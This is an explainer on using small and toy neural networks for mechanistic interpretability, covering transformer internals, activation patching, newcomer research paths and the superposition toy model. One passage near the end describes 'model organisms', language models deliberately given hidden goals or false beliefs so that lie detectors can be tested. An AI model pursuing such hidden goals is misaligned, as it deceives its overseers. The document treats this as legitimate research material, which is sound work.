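# Small and toy models as low-cost entry points to neural network interpretability

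## What small-model interpretability studies and what it costs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. A network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers through small repeated adjustments, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers try to work backwards from the numbers to an account of the computation that a person can follow. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

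Much of the published work concerns very small networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued that language models had become so large and complicated that it made sense to start with the simplest ones and work up. They studied networks with at most two layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96. A newcomer can study two-layer networks on a laptop. The results may not hold in the largest models. Elhage and colleagues expected only that their ideas would stay "at least partially relevant" there.

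### From text to a prediction

Most of these networks are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Given a prompt such as "The capital city of France is", such a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

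A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common words get one token each, while the tokenizer splits rare words into several ("antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five). The embedding, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, then turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

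The embedding at each token position is the start of that position's residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the components have added so far. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

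Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and in GPT-style models they never move it from a later token to an earlier one. At the word "is", a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". One set of matrices determines where the head copies from and another determines what it copies, so a researcher can study the two separately.

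MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and consist of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron measures how strongly the stream points in one direction and passes that number through a non-linear function that pushes most negative values towards zero. It then adds a second fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An attention layer and an MLP layer together make a block, and GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads in each.

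After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at "is" into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. If the model has learned the relevant fact, "Paris" gets the highest logit.

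Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full. In words:

```
logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix
```

For GPT-2 small, this splits the score for "Paris" into 157 terms: one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLP layers. The formula leaves out some constants and treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as a fixed factor. Each term measures only a direct contribution. If a head matters mainly because a later head uses its output, the later head's term includes that effect.

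### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what each part does, and checking the description. Each of the field's basic terms belongs to one of these steps.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Single neurons are a poor guide to features because many respond to several unrelated things.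 One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers use auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to try to separate the features.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "James Bond" appears early in a story and "James" appears again later. At "Bond", a first head copies into the stream the information that the preceding token was "James". At the later "James", a second head, called the induction head, gives a high weight to any position whose preceding token was "James", which here is the position of "Bond", and raises the logit for "Bond". The circuit needs two heads in successive layers, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with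 at least two attention layers.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. For example, a researcher could collect activations from French and English sentences and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language. Rai and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and the network may never use that information.

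Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution and looks at how the model's output changes. If deleting the induction head stops the model from completing "James" with "Bond", the head was necessary. Choosing a replacement for the removed contribution is tricky. Zeros may push the later layers into a state that never came up in training, so that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the head. Replacing the component's output with its average over many inputs is safer, but it can cause the same problem. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their average sits at the centre, where no real output falls.

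Activation patching avoids some of this by borrowing the replacement from another real input. Rai and colleagues describe three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital city of France is" and save all the activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital city of Italy is". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Italian prompt again, but swap in one component's activation from the French run.

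If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about which country the prompt is about. Researchers usually measure the gap between the two logits. For example, if "Paris" leads by 4 in the French run, trails by 4 in the Italian run and leads by 2 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points. Patching in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour at least partly. Patching an Italian activation into the French run tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a second component performs the same function as the first.

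### Three kinds of testbed

The cheap systems differ in how much their makers know in advance about the right answer.

A toy model is a very small network trained on artificial data to isolate one phenomenon. The researcher invents the features and decides how often each one occurs, so they can compare what the network represents with a known truth. The drawback is that someone must first guess correctly which aspects of real data matter.

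An algorithmic-task network learns a task with an exact rule. The researcher knows the rule but does not choose how the network solves the task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Only 12,769 pairs of inputs exist, so they could check the network on every one. Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is also an algorithmic-task network because the game's rules determine the state of the board after each move.

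A small pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, as large ones do, but runs on cheap hardware. The usual choices are GPT-2 small and the smaller models in Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. Nobody knows beforehand the correct explanation of how these models work internally.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Elhage and colleagues call their two-layer transformers "toy" models, although their training data would place them among small language models. They also removed the MLP layers, which they had had much less success in understanding, and they call this omission a major weakness of the work. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists architectural details, learning objective, training data and size as ways in which toy models may differ from large ones. Size gets most of the attention, perhaps because it is the easiest to report.

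### Sizes and memory

An ordinary transformer's parameter count follows from the width of its residual stream, *d*. Each block has four *d* × *d* matrices in its attention layer and two *d* × 4*d* matrices in its MLP layer, for a total of 12*d*² parameters. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of width 768, which contain 85 million parameters, and its vocabulary table adds 39 million. The modular-addition transformer has one block of width 128 and about 227,000 parameters in total. Othello-GPT has eight blocks of width 512 and about 25 million parameters.

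By contrast, the largest open models (whose weights anyone may download) have a trillion parameters or more. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Mistral Large 4 followed in October with 1 trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Network | Kind | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each |
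|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition toy, 5 features in 2 dimensions | toy model | 15 | 30 bytes |
| Superposition toy, 20 features in 5 dimensions | toy model | 120 | 240 bytes |
| Modular-addition transformer | algorithmic-task network | about 227,000 | 0.45 MB |
| Othello-GPT | algorithmic-task network | about 25 million | 50 MB |
| GPT-2 small | small pretrained language model | about 124 million | 0.25 GB |
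| Pythia suite | small pretrained language models at the lower end | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.14 to 24 GB |
| GPT-3 | frontier model of 2020, closed | 175 billion | 350 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | large open model | 1 trillion | 2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | large open model | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB |

The last column is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Full precision uses four bytes, the common 16-bit formats use two, and compressed formats use one byte or half a byte. The download sizes of Amazon's Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, are close to these estimates. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits, compared with predictions of 2.2 TB, 1.1 TB and 550 GB. The compressed files are larger than predicted partly because they also store scaling factors.

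GPT-2 small at full precision needs half a gigabyte of memory, which fits on any recent laptop without a graphics card. A trillion parameters at 16 bits fill 25 data-centre graphics cards of 80 GB each, with no room left for activations. Compression greatly reduces the memory needed. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes Meta running Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The weights fit in that memory at one byte per parameter but not at two. So by late 2026 a well-funded individual could hold a very large model in memory at home, and memory alone no longer explains why people work on small ones.

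### Time and access

Small models also save time. Patching every attention head of GPT-2 small in turn, on one pair of prompts, takes 144 runs. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads and each run takes about 1,400 times as much arithmetic, so the same sweep requires about 90,000 times as much computation. At the same processing speed, a sweep that takes ten seconds on GPT-2 small would take about ten days on GPT-3. One shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every component at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, as Rai and colleagues explain. These estimates are approximate, so a careful researcher will want to check them against actual patching. Many large open models, including Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time. This design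 reduces the computation needed for each run but adds a kind of component that GPT-2 small lacks.

Small models train quickly enough that researchers can repeat an experiment to check its result. Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition network from five different random starting points, then varied its depth and the modulus, to see whether their result was a fluke. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, one of their main runs takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A consumer graphics card could do that in about a minute at full speed, though it would take somewhat longer in practice. Training GPT-3 took about 500 million times as many operations, and nobody retrains a model of that size just to check whether the same circuit forms again.

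Every technique above except plain prompting requires access to the model's weights, because the researcher has to read activations and, for most techniques, change them. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return little besides text. Xinhua reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked third in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed. An outside researcher with enough hardware could therefore study the internals of a model close to the frontier, but not those of the two models ahead of it.

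A researcher who has a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. Sharkey and colleagues point out that biologists cannot do this with a brain. Free software such as TransformerLens handles much of the bookkeeping. The library's guide, *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that the field is young and small and "the bar for entry is low".

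### What "carrying over" means

Rai and colleagues use the term universality for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models. They say that if features and circuits are universal, findings from toy and small models will transfer to models nobody has examined; otherwise, researchers will have to study every model and task separately. In his glossary, Nanda calls the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a manageable family of circuits accounts for what networks learn in general, "probably false".

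Universality in this sense applies to findings. Methods and concepts can also carry over from small models to large ones, but showing that they do requires different evidence.

A finding from a small model carries over if the same mechanism appears in a larger one. Induction heads are the best early example. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he and his colleagues first found them in two-layer models and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. He called this the main evidence then available on whether such insights hold in larger models.

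A method transfers to another model if it still gives trustworthy results there. The logit lens, introduced on GPT-2, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which token ranks highest at that depth. Rai and colleagues report that it proved unreliable on some other models, including BLOOM, where in more than half of the earlier layers the top token was often just the input token. It also did badly on OPT 125M, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, so a method can fail to transfer even between models of the same size.

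A concept carries over if it still helps to explain the larger model, even if no particular circuit matches. For example, Elhage and colleagues worked out the idea of the residual stream as a shared channel on networks with two layers or fewer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it as a proposition about transformers with any number of blocks and builds on it to study how language models represent uncertainty. Carry-over is easier to claim for concepts than for the other two. The residual-stream picture holds for a standard transformer of any size because engineers build the network that way, but it does not by itself explain how the model arrives at "Paris".

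## How newcomers have used small models to publish

People who had no job in the field at the time wrote several well-known papers on small models. Small models that need little compute made this possible, as did free software, exercises and mentors. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, supplied a large share of this support. He wrote the TransformerLens library, several guides for beginners and a list of 200 open problems, and he has supervised many of the people who used them. Much of the evidence about entry into the field therefore comes from him, and he readily says he is biased about it.

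### From a free notebook to a paper

A beginner can start in Google Colab, which runs Python notebooks in a web browser and provides a free graphics card. In his early guides, Nanda thought this was enough to analyse models up to the size of GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. He thought beginners should attempt models of at most 6 or 7 billion parameters. A model too big for one graphics card takes much more work to set up.

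With TransformerLens, a user can load a model by name, run it on a prompt and get back the intermediate activations, ready to plot or overwrite. The library also offers 12 tiny language models with one to four layers, so a beginner can look at every attention head in turn.

Exercises teach newcomers what a model's activations mean. One of Nanda's early guides was largely a commentary on Callum McDougall's tutorials, which cover TransformerLens and induction heads. In ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course with free online material, learners write a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. Nanda tells beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code, since a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes. He also suggests rerunning a paper's experiments while reading it. Someone who has reproduced a result can begin original research by trying it on a different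 model.

Newcomers who want their own problem can choose from Nanda's list, where he grades each problem by difficulty and recommends the two easiest grades to beginners. Some problems need almost no programming. For example, his Neuroscope website shows the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron, and a beginner can look for what they have in common. Others involve training a small network on an algorithmic task, and Nanda considers these the most likely to end in a full explanation. In a third group, the newcomer checks whether a known circuit, such as the induction circuit, also appears in another model. These projects are fairly easy to start and give direct evidence on whether findings carry over between models.

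Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, fit the whole process into a weekend. Nanda wrote a short guide for one of these events and warned participants who chose language models not to expect to finish anything. The mistake he sees most often in junior researchers is giving an elaborate explanation for something simple. For example, a head that seems to track a character's surname through a story may just be an induction head.

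Newcomers who are accepted can then join a mentoring programme. The main one is MATS (originally SERI MATS), which pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for several months of full-time work. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that he was mentoring nine people at once. He held weekly check-ins and spent about two hours a week on each project. His trainees spent much of their first month on the same public guide. Trainees can also produce results during the training phase. One group took two weeks to show that sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had applied to an MLP layer, also find interpretable features in the outputs of attention layers.

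Newcomers usually publish their work first as a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. A preprint may follow, then a paper at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the conference that hosts it. Nanda thinks beginners overestimate how good a result must be for a preprint or a workshop. To post on the usual preprint server, a newcomer without academic contacts needs an endorsement from someone who has already posted several papers there.

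### How new the newcomers were

Nanda's own project on modular addition began outside any institution. In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a long forum post with a Colab notebook containing the code. They worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 and used this to study grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training data. They recommended the topic to people entering the field because the models were tiny and the work was easy to do in a notebook.

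Nanda called this an independent research project, but he was not a beginner. After a mathematics degree at Cambridge, he had spent a year on three internships at AI safety groups, including one at DeepMind. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, who founded this line of research, and helped write the framework paper that the grokking analysis draws on. In the later conference paper, he thanked the Anthropic team for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

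More people helped turn the post into that paper. Tom Lieberum had already built the minimal version of the experiment and noticed a periodic pattern inside the network. According to the contribution list of Nanda and colleagues, Jess Smith, another independent researcher, explored other random starting points and settings. Lawrence Chan, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far the results held for other small transformers and contributed heavily to the writing. Nanda credits him with almost all the work of getting the paper through peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it in 2023 as a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance.

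In a later review of the forum post, Nanda tried to estimate the work's effect on the field. The paper had received over 100 citations in less than a year, though he discounts many as routine references to show that the field exists. At least one of his MATS trainees said he had entered the field because of it. The Twitter announcement drew about 300,000 views, and Nanda guesses that this attracted more people than publication at ICLR did. He also thinks people overrate the results.

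After the grokking project, Nanda could explain how a network adds numbers but not how it combines permutations of five objects, another task on which networks grok. When he mentioned this at a party, Sam Marks and Joe Benton suggested that the answer lay in representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices. Marks later sent him a draft of the algorithm. Bilal Chughtai, an independent researcher, took up the problem with support from MATS. This led to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Chughtai wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper.

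The experiments required training many networks, which is easier when the networks are small. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer from 50 random starting points on the permutation task. They also trained another 56 networks, covering seven mathematical groups with two architectures and four starting points each. They needed this many runs to see that networks trained on the same task learn different versions of the same general algorithm. Of the newcomers discussed here, Chughtai comes closest to being an outsider with cheap equipment, but other people supplied the puzzle and a first draft of its solution, and Nanda completed the algorithm and supervised the work.

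In the same year, Nanda told The Inside View that there was apparently a fairly compelling rebuttal of the paper's main claim. He had not yet read it, but said that he and his co-authors might have misunderstood the algorithm.

Some projects took only days. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that he did most of his follow-up on the Othello network in about 20 hours over one weekend. He found that simple probes can read the board if they test whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. But Nanda was an experienced researcher who knew from earlier work what to try, and Kenneth Li and colleagues had already built the testbed and run into the puzzle of why simple probes seemed to fail.

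The same qualification applies to a later personal project on Othello. Wong (2025) reports spending 16 hours over two days identifying several new features in a network and using them to interpret part of an attention head. The network had about 6 million parameters and played on a smaller, six-by-six board, where 99.97% of its predicted moves were legal. But Wong had already completed a separate project replicating the earlier results, and made improvements after the two days. The total time for all these stages would be a better guide to what a beginner should expect.

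The fourth case involved a real language model, GPT-2 small, which was then four years old. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained the main job of one of its attention heads, which is to make a word less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. McDougall and Arthur Conmy, both independent, shared the lead with Cody Rushing of the University of Texas at Austin. In their accompanying forum post, the three say they did the work in the 2023 round of SERI MATS, with Nanda and Thomas McGrath as mentors.

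Again, "independent" did not mean inexperienced. McDougall wrote the tutorials that Nanda recommended to beginners, and Conmy had already co-written a paper on another circuit in GPT-2 small. Neither had an employer in the field, but GPT-2 small let them do a useful project without a company's computers or private models.

### What the success stories leave out

MATS keeps a public page for each paper, with its authors, abstract and citations. These pages help readers trace a particular result, but they are less useful for judging the programme, because counting papers per participant requires deciding who took part, and the sources differ on that. The page for the paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues lists only McDougall and Rushing as fellows, but according to the forum post, all three leads took part. Nanda also called Conmy one of his current MATS scholars in the 2023 interview.

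Failed projects are a larger problem because they are rarely published in any form. They must be common, since Nanda tells beginners to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to drop the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising. This is sensible advice for a learner, but it means readers can't tell from a list of papers whether four good ones came from ten attempts or several hundred. A programme could fix this by recording every project at the start and reporting what became of each one.

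It is also hard to tell how much the mentors matter. Nanda says that people entirely new to the field often publish a top conference paper within a few months in his group. He also says that public research output helps applicants find a mentor, so those who get one may already be unusually capable. Without comparing them to similar applicants who were turned away, nobody can separate the effect of mentoring from the effect of selection. Comparing one year's group with the next does not solve this, because the tools also change. Nanda noticed a striking improvement among his trainees over about six months and attributed much of it to better AI coding tools.

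The cases are not independent, because Nanda wrote or supervised all of them except Wong's project, which builds on his work. In 2023 he casually estimated that 30 to 50 people worked in the field, so the nine he was mentoring would have equalled roughly a fifth to a third of it. This suggests that the record of newcomers entering the field depends heavily on one unusually active teacher. Small models might not have brought in nearly as many people without him.

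A published paper can be wrong. Nanda wrote in 2025 that at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was surely substantially false. He also warns beginners that peer review is noisy, citing a NeurIPS experiment in which a second committee would have rejected half of the spotlight papers. Publication still helps newcomers because it shows employers that they can finish a piece of research, which is a reason to expect papers to lead to jobs even when the results turn out to matter little.

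### Starting in 2025 and 2026

Nanda rewrote his advice in September 2025. He now recommends spending at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before starting more ambitious work. GPT-2 small is still the practice model. Beginners should be able to write code that applies activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders to it, but they don't need to train the autoencoders themselves. Websites such as Neuronpedia let people browse the features of trained autoencoders without writing code.

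One of his exercises shows how much a newcomer can do in a short session. The aim is to make GPT-2 small write happier text by changing its activations:

1. Have a commercial language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 small on all 64 and save the residual stream at a middle layer, leaving out the first token of each prompt, where activations are often abnormal.
3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
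4. Add the resulting vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 small writes new text, and have the commercial model rate how happy the text is.

The learner has to try several strengths for the added vector, since the effect depends heavily on the strength. If the ratings rise, the direction influences the model's tone, but this does not show that the model itself uses the direction to represent happiness.

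For research beyond practice, Nanda named Qwen3 as a good default. Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, available in a wide range of sizes. Each model can answer directly or reason at length first. Most are dense, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which Nanda advises beginners to avoid where possible because their size requires more graphics cards. The biggest open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, are therefore hard for beginners to use.

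AI assistants have changed how newcomers work. Nanda wants learners to use them for most coding tasks and to practise by explaining each technique to a chatbot that has been given a survey of the field and told not to flatter. He thinks these systems struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so they are helpful to beginners, but beginners will also find it hard to notice their mistakes. One of his trainees used GPT-5 to build, within a day, a working agent that looks for differences between two models. A beginner in 2022 would have spent much of that day getting code to run. Industry laboratories still expect stronger engineering than his course teaches, because their researchers work in large shared codebases.

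The suggested projects have moved away from tiny networks too. Nanda now points newcomers to "model organisms", language models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal or a false belief. As with a toy model, a beginner knows part of the right answer in advance and can check whether a lie detector or some other tool finds it. He also recommends models that reason at length before answering. Most existing techniques examine a single pass through the network, while such a model makes thousands of passes and picks a token at random after each one. One alternative is to delete a sentence from the model's written reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and see how often the final answer changes. This requires no access to activations, but it does require restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which anyone can do with open weights.

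## Theory from toy models of superposition

At most 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream can be at right angles to one another, so the model cannot give each of its roughly 50,000 tokens a direction at right angles to all the others. It also has to represent people, places, languages and grammar. Superposition would explain how the model can represent all of these, because it lets directions overlap and the model tolerates some of the resulting errors.

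Researchers had suspected superposition for years, partly because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to demonstrate it in networks where they knew every feature. These networks are much simpler than the two-layer transformers Elhage had studied a year earlier, because they have no attention heads and are not trained on text.

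### The network and its data

The input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature is active is *p* = 1 − *S*, which is easier to work with than *S*. The features are independent of one another.

The network compresses the *n* numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore the original list:

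```
h  = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)
```

Each feature has its own column in the matrix *W*, which gives the feature's direction in the *m*-dimensional space. The network reads the feature back by measuring how far *h* points along that same direction. It then adds a constant, the bias *b*, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by importance:

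```
loss = sum over features of  importance × (x − x′)²
```

The researcher sets the importance of each feature in a toy model. In a language model, a feature's importance would correspond to how much it helps predict the next token.

The diagonal entries of the matrix *WᵀW* show how strongly each feature reaches its own output. The other entries show how much each feature leaks into other features' outputs, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Restoring every feature perfectly would require ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible when *n* is larger than *m*.

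Without the ReLU, representing more than *m* features never helps. The best linear network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis does. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative leaks whenever the affected feature is inactive. Sparsity also helps, since a leak does no harm when the feature causing it is zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important. As they made the features rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually the most important ones did too.

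### The smallest case

Two equally important features and one dimension are enough to show why it is useful for features to share a dimension. Here *h* is a single number, and there are two obvious solutions.

It can store only the first feature, with *W* = [1, 0]. The first output is then always correct. The second output can only be a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, *p*/2. A number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the second feature has an average square of *p*/3. The expected squared error is this minus the square of the mean:

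```
cost of storing one feature = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4
```

Alternatively, it can store both features in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, for example at 0.9 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. Both features are active with probability *p*², and the smaller of two such numbers has an average square of 1/6. Since the network makes this error twice:

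```
cost of storing both = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3
```

Superposition therefore has the lower loss when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dividing by *p* and collecting terms gives 7*p*/12 < 1/3, or *p* < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
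| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

For rare features, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to *p*, while the loss from sharing a dimension shrinks with *p*². At *p* = 0.05, dropping a feature causes about 19 times as much loss as sharing.

The threshold also depends on the features' importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, no greater than 1, the same calculation shows that sharing is better when *p* is below 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). For *I* = 0.1, this threshold is 0.16. An unimportant feature therefore has to be rare before the benefit of representing it outweighs the errors this causes on the important one.

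At the threshold, the two solutions have equal loss but quite different weights, so the best second weight jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, using the term loosely to mean a sudden switch. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks at each setting. The resulting map had three regions, where the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first.

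Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for networks without biases. When both features are common and important, the best network may give them the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each, so that both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. For two equally important features, this gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as storing one and predicting the other's mean, so the threshold stays at 4/7. But larger weights can slightly improve the opposite-pair strategy. At *p* = 4/7, weights of about ±1.06 reduce its loss by 3%, so a trained network need not switch at exactly 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly in places, which explains a blurry patch in the map.

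### Pairs, pentagons and other arrangements

With more dimensions, features can share them in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature received. They defined a feature's dimensionality as the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the features' vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features with opposite vectors of equal length score 1/2 each, because both vectors contribute equally to the sum.

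If features could spread out in any way, one would expect these scores to slide down smoothly as features became rarer. Instead they clustered at particular fractions, each of which matched a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
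| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can contain many small shapes of this kind at right angles to one another, so that a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Their interference is always negative, so the ReLU removes it unless both features are active. In a regular pentagon with vectors of length 1, each feature causes interference of +0.31 in each of its two neighbours and −0.81 in each of the other two. The network needs a small negative bias to reduce the positive interference, and longer vectors to compensate for that bias.

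These shapes depend on the features being alike. In a pentagon of features that were each active 5% of the time, making one feature rarer let the others move into its space. Below some frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the fifth feature.

When two features tend to occur together, the network places them at right angles if it has room and side by side if it does not. When it has very little room, it merges them and represents only their sum. Features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other, where their interference is harmless. These patterns predict which features will share a neuron, and suggest that the features active in one narrow kind of text may hardly overlap.

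The networks described so far only store features, but Elhage and colleagues also trained one to calculate the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. If neurons aren't shared, each input needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs. When inputs were rarely nonzero, the network handled more than 20 by using the same neurons for several inputs, which caused some errors. Superposition can therefore affect the steps of a calculation as well as its stored results.

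### What the toy model assumes

Others soon reproduced the main results, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student. The results are therefore very likely correct for these networks. Whether they apply to language models depends on how much the toy models' assumptions matter.

The toy model starts from a list of features, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Without one, nobody can run the most direct test of superposition, which would be to count the model's features and compare the total with its width. Elhage and colleagues also did not settle on a definition of a feature, though their working idea was a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron.

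Features in text are not independent. For example, a feature for French and a feature for French word endings will usually be active together. The experiments with correlated features relax the independence assumption, but only for simple groups of features that always or never occur together. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they were far from a full theory of the geometry when features differ.

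The loss may be the biggest difference between the toy network and a language model. The toy network is trained to reconstruct every input, weighted by importance. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so keeping a feature that makes no difference to later text does not lower its loss. The effect of a leak also differs. In the toy model, each leak goes straight to one output, and a single squared error measures the harm. A language model has many layers that read from the same residual stream, so the harm depends on which components read the leak and what they do with it.

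Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the map of ignored, shared and dedicated features looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function, so exact thresholds such as 4/7 may not hold outside the toy model.

The assumption of sparsity is easier to defend. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who must appear far less than once in a million tokens. They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry, which they said seemed "too elegant to be true".

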